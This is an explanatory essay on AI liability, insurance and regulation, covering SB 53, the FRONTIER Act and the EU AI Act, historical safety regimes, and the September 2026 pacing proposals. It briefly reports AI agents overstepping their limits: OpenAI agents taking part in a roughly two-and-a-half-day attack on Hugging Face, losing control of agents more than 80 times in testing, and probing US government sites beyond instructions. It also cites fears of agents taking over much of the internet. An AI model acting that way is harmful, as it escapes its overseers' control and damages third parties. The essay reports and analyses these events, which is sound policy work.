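Even a company that can pay for harm may not be very worried about having to. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance did not cover the full amount. Just over a year later, investors valued Anthropic at about a thousand times the settlement. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

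### What insurers now cover

Until recently, most business insurance covered harm from AI by default because the policies didn't mention it. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how this "silent AI" cover is ending. In January 2026, the organization that drafts standard American policies introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI. One removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" a model that produces text, images, code or other content. If an engineer used a chatbot for one small part of a design and an accident followed, the insurer and the policyholder could easily disagree about whether the accident arose out of AI.

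Insurers worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose 1,000 businesses each have a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer will pay about $10 million a year and almost never more than $20 million. If the businesses all use the same AI model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but each year the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion.

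Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk information to insurers, says many businesses have lost insurance cover without replacing it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*). Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries that businesses will use less AI as a result. A business without cover might also ask its AI supplier to accept the risk, which would put some pressure on developers. But a blanket exclusion applies to every developer's models, however careful the developer is, so it doesn't reward care.

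Some insurers do sell AI cover, including start-ups such as Armilla and Testudo and established companies such as Munich Re. According to Trout, their policies cover small and medium-sized accidents to customers, where the need is least. Policies generally exclude acts of war, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its insurance might be inadequate and that insurers might lack the expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

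### New liability laws

The European Union updated its general law on defective products before it dropped its planned law on AI liability. Member countries have until December 9, 2026, to put the new version into effect. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was negligent. The person must still show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but a court can presume either one if the technology makes proof too difficult. The law covers harm to individuals, so a business whose files an AI agent destroyed would have to rely on other laws.

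In the United States, liability still depends mostly on state law. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let people sue the makers of defective AI systems under federal law. A few months earlier, Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed a bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits over professional use of their models if the developers published technical details about those models. Neither bill has become law.

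### Character.AI

The best-known American lawsuits over harm from AI involve Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had become deeply attached to one of the characters, took his own life. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. Character.AI argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground and let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product.

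Other families also sued. In November 2025, before any jury had ruled, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The lawsuits were probably only part of the reason, because regulators were also investigating companion chatbots by then. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the cases.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy. People with unsettled claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. If a court awarded ten families $10 million each, $32 million would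 pay less than a third of the total, even if they were the only creditors.

Some of the families could also sue Google, which paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders. Victims of a small developer with no such partner might get very little compensation.

### Disasters too large to insure

Nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and no insurer could pay for an engineered pandemic. A company that expects such a disaster to bankrupt it has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $1 trillion or $10 trillion. The government could insure the damage that private companies can't cover and charge developers a yearly premium, much like a tax on risk. Trout also argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should help prevent the largest ones.

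Another solution, which the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024, is to charge companies extra for near misses. Suppose that for every disaster costing $1 trillion there are 1,000 smaller accidents with the same cause. If a company paid an extra $1 billion for each smaller accident, the payments would add up to the cost of the disaster, even if the disaster never happened. The Hugging Face breach might qualify as a near miss. But a court would have to estimate how close the company had come to something worse, and experts disagree widely about that. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation for the actual harm, which would limit the award for a near miss that did little damage.

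### Proving what caused the harm

When a reactor leaks, investigators can usually trace the radiation to it. If a terrorist made a weapon using several AI models, published papers and a hired chemist, showing that one model made the difference would be much harder. The developer would also argue that the terrorist was to blame. aashishreddy suggests requiring companies to keep records that let investigators reconstruct what happened, and having the law presume in some cases that the model caused the harm.

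Such rules could work for agents, since a company can record every action an agent takes on its servers. They would be much less effective for open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Courts will probably remain unable to deal with harm that builds up slowly, such as workers losing skills, because there is no single accident to investigate.

### Pricing risk without reducing it

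An insurer can make money from a dangerous industry without making it safer, if it charges enough. Critics often cite insurance against hacking as an example. In 2017, when the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused billions of dollars of damage, American insurers paid out only 32% of the premiums they collected for it. They rely heavily on exclusions and on crude measures of risk, such as a customer's size and industry. After a breach, some have also steered customers toward lawyers who discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because a victim could use the report in court.

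Trout accepts much of this criticism but points out that even a crude price gives companies a reason to do less of a dangerous activity. Insurers can also require specific precautions. Many now cover a company against hacking only if its staff log in with a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to their phones. An AI insurer could similarly require companies to run dangerous tests in a secure sandbox.

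There is good evidence that insurers can reduce harm when they price each customer's risk. In the 1990s Michigan closed a state fund that had paid for leaks from underground fuel tanks, so owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old or badly equipped tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White (2011) compared Michigan with neighboring states that kept their funds and found that leaks fell by more than 20%. Pricing risk this way would be harder for frontier AI models, because nobody can tell which model is more dangerous as easily as an insurer can look up a tank's age and equipment.

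Strict liability would make insurers more likely to reduce harm, because a clever legal defense would save them less money. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole AI industry might even prefer to keep safety standards low. If one company adopted a much better safeguard, courts could start to expect it of the others, and the insurer would have to pay for their failure to use it.

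## Testing and licensing by law

Under liability, a company decides how careful to be and pays damages after someone is hurt. A law can also set requirements in advance. It can make a company publish what it knows about a product's dangers, require the product to meet a standard, or keep it off the market until a regulator approves it. The United States has regulated drugs mainly by approval and cars mainly by standards, while its AI laws rely mostly on disclosure.

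### How a rule changes a product

A disclosure rule forbids nothing, so it changes a product only if somebody reads what the company publishes and acts on it, or if managers fix a problem because they would be embarrassed to describe it. The advantage is that a legislature can pass one without knowing what a safe product looks like.

A product standard requires someone to define what counts as safe enough, but it protects careful companies from careless rivals. Armstrong and colleagues' race model has no regulator, but we can add one to the earlier example, in which the leader was ahead by 0.2 and could win only by keeping its safety at 0.4 or lower. Suppose a law stops both companies from going below 0.5. The leader can now choose almost 0.7, the legal minimum plus its lead, and still win, because the rival can't legally cut safety enough to overtake it. The chance of disaster falls from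 60% to about 30%, and two-thirds of that improvement comes from the leader doing more than the law requires. But the regulator has to be able to measure safety, which is much harder for an AI model than for a car's brakes.

If a product needs approval before sale, the company has to prove that it is safe and loses sales until it does, whereas under a standard the regulator has to catch unsafe products. Companies therefore drop projects they don't expect to be able to prove safe, often before outsiders have heard of them, which makes it hard to count the good and bad products that approval prevents.

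### Drugs

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without testing it. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against bacterial infections, by dissolving it in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the medicine only because the label called it an "elixir," which meant that it contained alcohol, but it had none.

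A bill to reform drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed it, and from 1938 companies had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. They could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected or took more time.

In September 1960 Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the evidence thin and kept asking for more, and each request restarted the review period. In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug because doctors had linked it to babies born with missing or shortened limbs. More than 10,000 such babies were born worldwide, and there were 17 known cases in the United States. Some of the American mothers had taken samples that Merrell gave to more than 1,000 doctors in what it called clinical trials. The FDA did not control such trials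 at the time.

Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval, however long it took. It also gave the FDA control over testing on people.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law did more harm than good. Companies introduced an average of more than 40 new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962, but about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. He attributed nearly all of the drop to the law. Peltzman also found little sign that it had spared patients many useless drugs, since doctors had already learned to stop prescribing those.

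The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, however, and it also fell in countries without such a law. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which had tightened its safety checks but did not require proof that drugs worked. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the law, the law halved it, which is a large loss but much smaller than Peltzman's figures suggest.

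A review required by the 1962 law also gives reason to doubt his claim about useless drugs. The FDA had to review the drugs it had let onto the market since 1938. By 1984 it had ruled on most of 3,443 products and found 1,051 of them ineffective. Many had been sold for years, so doctors had not been very good at weeding them out.

Requiring approval gives regulators a reason to be too cautious. An official who approves a drug as harmful as thalidomide will be blamed for it, while nobody can name the patients who died waiting for a good drug. An AI regulator would feel the same pressure, although delays would often do less harm. Unlike a patient with no treatment, most businesses can wait a few weeks and keep using last month's model.

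### Cars

Congress took a different approach to cars, which don't need government approval before they are sold. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety, and in March 1966 the president of General Motors apologized to a Senate committee for having Nader investigated. That September a vehicle safety law took effect. It let a federal agency set standards, and from 1968 new cars had to have features such as seat belts and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Carmakers certify their own cars. The agency buys and tests cars, and can order a recall.

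Charles Kahane (2015) estimated for the agency that vehicle safety technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. He counted the lives saved by each technology whether or not a standard had required carmakers to install it, so the law accounts for only part of the total.

Peltzman was skeptical of this law too. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he used trends from before the law to predict later road deaths, and found actual deaths were no lower than predicted. He thought drivers who felt safer took more risks. Fewer people died inside cars than predicted, but more pedestrians died and there were more crashes. If safety equipment makes a crash 20% less likely to kill, crashes have to become 25% more common to cancel the benefit.

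Leon Robertson (1977) replied that Peltzman's figures for people outside cars included motorcyclists, whose numbers were growing quickly for reasons unrelated to car standards. John Graham and Steven Garber (1984) found that reasonable changes to Peltzman's equations led to estimates that the standards saved lives. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) found that state laws requiring seat belt use reduced deaths inside cars, with no significant rise in deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. Some drivers may well offset part of the benefit by driving less carefully, but the evidence that they offset all of it is weak. In Gan's model of AI companies, too, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research.

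### What AI laws require

By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws regulating developers of the most capable AI models. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's guide, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face the strictest requirements. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

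| Law | Main duties of large developers | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, publish risk assessments of new models, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in danger) | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
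| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Document the model and summarize its training data. Above 10²⁵ operations, also test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and secure the model | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

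SB 53 makes it an offense for a large developer to break its own framework, as Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty for as long as it stays in the framework. But the company still writes the framework, and can weaken a promise by publishing a new version and explaining why.

Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It was the first state law to require developers to hire an outside auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on January 1, 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, so a weak framework could pass if the company followed it.

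The state penalties are too small to matter much financially. At its late-2026 revenue, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. The largest European fine for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion. The European Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model. It has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2026. Many developers signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

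None of these laws makes a developer wait for approval. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they act too late. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for later laws. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), California will publish yearly summaries of incidents from 2027, with names removed, and a state department must recommend updates to the law every year.

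### The first attempts at enforcement

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had probably broken California's SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the state's attorney general can bring a case under the law.

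Attorney General Rob Bonta was already investigating the Hugging Face breach and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that the company found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI later acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give the state details of every case.

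The complaint's heading cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. One likely reason is that SB 53 provides for fines, while nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop or fix whatever endangers the public. If California wins, the strongest control on AI testing in the United States will come from a law that long predates AI agents.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is also relying on an old law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Axios then reported that executives would also have to testify (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). A year earlier the FTC had ordered seven companies to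 explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices. A company that advertises a secure test environment and doesn't have one may have deceived its customers. By itself, this gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 partly limits this by requiring them to publish something, though they can still be vague. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It typically gets the company to accept an order, then fines it if it breaks the order, as it did with Facebook, which paid $5 billion in 2019.

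### Who gets to make the rules

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them. The order affects California most, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state law, although Congress can. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal attempt since the order, arguing that neither a president nor an agency has that power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

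The three state frontier laws are nearly alike. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* shows the same core requirement in all of them, and New York rewrote parts of its law to match California's. Companies argue that they can't build a different model for each state, which is a good argument against 50 conflicting laws but applies less to laws this similar. It matters more whether a federal law would be stronger or weaker than the state laws it replaced.

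In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call reported that it would override state laws on how companies develop models, but only for three years. Their next version, the FRONTIER Act, has no such time limit. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, the bill would work as follows:

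- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also hire a federally licensed evaluator with access to their records at any time.
- An evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the development, release or internal use of the model.
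- A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on fresh findings. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

This would be much stronger than any state law, since no state's frontier law lets it halt a model. But the evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass with expected benefits of $11 billion, even if most of the benefits went to its developer and the losses fell on strangers. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would still make the first decision to release a dangerous model. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the bill dropped the earlier draft's protection for whistleblowers, so an employee could lose their job for reporting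 a danger.

The Senate has been negotiating separately. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft by two Republicans, John Thune and Ted Cruz, and a Democrat, Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block some releases, subject to court challenge. The draft would override state laws too. In September the senators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the tests.

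Trahan released an updated summary of her bill on November 19. If the bill doesn't pass by early January, it will expire with the current Congress. The next Congress, with both houses under Democratic control after the midterms, would then have to start again.

### Certifying a model like an airliner

Before a new American airliner can carry paying passengers, its manufacturer must agree with the FAA on the rules the design has to meet, and show by analysis and testing that it meets each one. The wing, for example, must hold for at least three seconds under one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. The FAA also approves the factory, and can ground the planes later.

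In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive proposed a similar system for AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, but that the hacking abilities of its Claude Mythos Preview model had made the danger plain. His proposal has these parts:

1. Every model above a certain amount of training compute would undergo tests by a qualified outsider.
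2. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government could block the model's release, or reverse it, if the risk in one of those areas was unacceptable.
4. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

The outsider could be a government agency or a private organization that the government licenses and inspects. In the race model, a rule like this would set the legal minimum for every company that sells in the United States, including those that never signed a voluntary accord.

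AI testing can't yet provide the assurance that aviation testing does. Engineers know how much load a wing will bear in flight, but nobody can say how severe an attack a model will face. The FAA expects manufacturers to show that a catastrophic failure is likely no more than about once in a billion flight hours. An AI evaluator can report that six weeks of attempts failed to make a model do something dangerous, which is useful but much weaker evidence. Certifying a new type of aircraft also typically takes five to nine years, while AI companies replace their models every few months.

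Aviation's record is also mixed. The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX and certified a plane with a fatal flaw. But it had the power to ground the plane, and after the second crash it did so for 20 months. American regulators have no such clear power over an AI model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Whether regulation would serve the big companies

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules to serve themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is how regulation usually works. Rules raise costs for everyone, but a large company can spread those costs over more sales. If audits and tests cost $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue but 10% of the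 revenue of a start-up with $50 million in sales.

Drug law gives this argument some support. Lacy Thomas (1990) found that after 1962 the new requirements badly hurt research at smaller American drug companies. The largest ones lost some productivity too, but they gained more from having fewer competitors.

The usual reply is that AI laws exempt small companies, which is convincing for SB 53. A start-up with $50 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a framework, and very few start-ups train models large enough for the law to cover. The reply is less convincing for Amodei's proposal, which would apply to any model above a compute threshold, whatever its maker earns. A new company with one model and no revenue would have to wait for approval while its investors' money ran out. The government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or testing small companies' models first.

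Companies can also capture the rules by keeping them weak. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on June 2, 2026, the day after Trump signed an order on AI security. A company that would rather face one mild federal law than several strict state laws has as much to gain from lobbying as one that wants to shut out start-ups. It therefore makes more sense to judge a proposal by what it would do than by who supports it.

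Officials could also misuse the power. The Trump administration punished Anthropic for the limits it set on military use, and a government that could withhold a license would have had a stronger means of punishment. Amodei's proposal limits the power to block a model to the four risks and calls for protection against political favoritism. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary of Commerce to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing, with appeal to the courts. Those safeguards would help a company that could afford to stay off the market while it fought the case.

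### Writing rules for a moving target

A law written before a danger is understood may require the wrong precautions. Amodei shared this worry in 2024, when he had mixed feelings about SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed. He describes a similar problem with Anthropic's framework: with a fixed list of requirements, 95% of the effort could go into things that hardly matter. A company can revise its framework in a week, but a legislature may take years to amend a law.

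Compute thresholds are already a poor fit for some models. DeepSeek's published figures imply that it used roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1's base model, a thirtieth of the American threshold, yet R1 came close to OpenAI's best public model. The FRONTIER Act would let an official raise its thresholds by regulation, but the July summary mentions no power to lower them. Without that power, Congress would have to pass another law if someone found a way to train a dangerous model below the thresholds.

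A law can avoid some of this by setting the goal and leaving the tests to a regulator. The FAA and the car safety agency both update their standards without needing a new act of Congress each time. California's yearly review serves the same purpose more slowly. Waiting for certainty can also do harm, as the sulfanilamide deaths showed.

### Finding people who can test

Governments have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models, because companies pay them far more. The FDA once had too few reviewers as well. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies for each application and spend the money on staff. The typical approval time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Critics say the fees also made the FDA see companies as its customers.

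Licensing private evaluators would bring in more experts, but it matters who chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where owners had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

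Illinois and the FRONTIER Act would both let developers hire their own auditors or evaluators. Under the federal bill, the government would at least license the evaluators, and Congress's auditors would report every year on the evaluators' independence. Assigning auditors and evaluators centrally would be a small change to either law, and the Gujarat results suggest it might do more than a larger fine.

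### Whether development would move abroad

AI companies have less reason to move to countries with looser rules because most of these laws apply to whoever sells in a market, wherever the engineers work. Anthropic would still have to comply with European rules if it moved to Singapore and kept its European customers, and no developer has yet given up the American market to escape a state law. A more common response is to delay or withhold a product. In 2024 Meta said it would not release some new models in the EU because the rules there were unpredictable. Similarly, in the years after 1962 drug companies often introduced new medicines in Britain before the United States.

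The objection is harder to answer for foreign developers who don't need American customers. The best open-weight model, from China, was 93 days behind the best closed one in early December 2026. If approval took three months and Chinese companies didn't have to wait, they could catch up with the models on sale in the United States. Two weeks of testing would use up about a seventh of the lead. A law could also keep unapproved models off American cloud services, but it couldn't stop someone abroad from downloading one and using it against American targets. Addressing that would require an agreement between governments.

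### Models that nobody has released

Approval at release is sufficient only if a product is harmless until it is sold. The Hugging Face breach involved models that OpenAI was still testing, and Anthropic's four break-ins also happened during tests. Frontier companies also use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a model could help build its successor before a regulator had examined either one. A rule that delayed releases might even lengthen the time companies spend using powerful models in private.

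The state laws regulate internal use only lightly. SB 53 requires large developers to send California a summary of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, according to the National Law Review. Illinois will also require regular summaries. Models may improve substantially in the three months between reports. Amodei's proposal includes automated research among the risks to test for, but it would only give the government the power to block or reverse a release.

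An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend even a company's internal use of AI. But the Secretary would first have to find an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach probably wouldn't have met that threshold, and OpenAI didn't know about it in time to tell anyone.

Drug law had the same gap until 1962, when Congress began regulating the trials themselves. Before that, American women were taking thalidomide in Merrell's trials while Kelsey was refusing to approve it. The equivalent for AI would be to set a standard for the sandbox and monitoring that a company must have in place before it tests a model that can hack, and to give inspectors the right to check them. Such a standard would be easier to write than a definition of a safe model, because a sandbox is ordinary software with a clear purpose, and inspectors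 could try to break out of it.

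## Agreeing to slow down

A company that waits alone gives all its rivals time to catch up, and a law that makes American companies wait still gives foreign developers that time. Both problems would shrink if enough of the leading developers slowed down together. In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies said they wanted to do this. Most of them meant pacing, which is slowing gains in capability, but not stopping development, so that safety work can keep up.

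### What an agreement needs

The parties to a pacing agreement have to choose something to measure, such as the computing power that goes into a model or its score on a test. They then set a limit and the conditions for raising it. Each also needs a way to catch the others cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they have built.

The agreement also has to include enough competitors. Suppose five companies are at the frontier and the last is two months behind the leader. If the other four pause for one month, the leader will still be ahead when they start again. If they pause for three, the fifth company will pass them all. So an agreement has to cover every developer that could close the gap before the pause ends. A shorter pause needs fewer companies to sign, but it leaves less time for safety work.

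### The biologists' moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result, called recombinant DNA, in bacteria. They mostly used a species that lives in the human gut, and some feared that it might escape from the laboratory carrying genes that cause cancer or antibiotic resistance. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put genes from animal viruses into them.

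Seven months later about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories, and sometimes a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits.

Nobody seems to have broken the moratorium. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the letter's signers included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had done the most to develop it. The pause was also short, and the letter included a call for the meeting that ended it. Perhaps most important, scientists work for credit and get it by publishing, so anyone who broke the moratorium would have had to reveal it in print to gain anything.

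Compliance with the Asilomar rules was voluntary until June 1976, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, turned them into guidelines. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its grants. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it, then destroyed the results and repeated the work. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

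The guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiments to a high-security laboratory in England to comply. The start-up Genentech and its partners used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover, and produced human insulin first.

Like Genentech, frontier AI companies make money by selling products, so one that kept training in secret could profit without ever publishing its methods. No single funder can cut them all off, and a seven-month wait would hurt them far more than publishing a paper late hurt Berg.

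### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other much less than the biologists did, but they still limited their nuclear missiles. In May 1972 each agreed not to build more launchers for long-range missiles for five years, except for some submarine launchers to replace older ones. Each could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, without sending inspectors, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

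The weakness was that satellites could count launchers but not warheads. One missile can carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Both countries put more warheads on the missiles they were allowed to keep, and their combined stock of long-range warheads roughly doubled over the next decade.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned a class of shorter-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's compliance. They destroyed 2,692 missiles. For 13 years American inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a plant in Utah. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, but by then the treaty had lasted more than 30 years.

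Countries began signing a ban on biological weapons in April 1972, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history.

A big AI data center uses as much electricity as a city, so it is about as easy to find as a missile silo. But nobody can tell from a satellite whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Limiting only the number of data centers would leave companies free to get more out of each one, so inspectors would have to go inside.

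### September 2026

By September 9, OpenAI was calling for a slower AI race (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Around then, Sam Altman told his staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), a detailed plan published on September 12, gives two reasons for changing course. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

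Amodei also explains why he had not supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own in any coherent way, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company lets in embedded evaluators.
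2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all responded favorably. Altman said the shift would have a downside but would be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international measurements and common rules for reporting incidents.

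Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer, and within hours it paused training of its latest models. This was its second halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). But President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes."

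### Two proposals in November

On November 30 Anthropic and OpenAI published new proposals within hours of each other. Anthropic's, by Dario Amodei, outlined a law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks whenever they started developing it or using it internally, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Auditors would also stage mock attacks to test how well a company protected its models from theft. The government would block new models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself.

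OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be.

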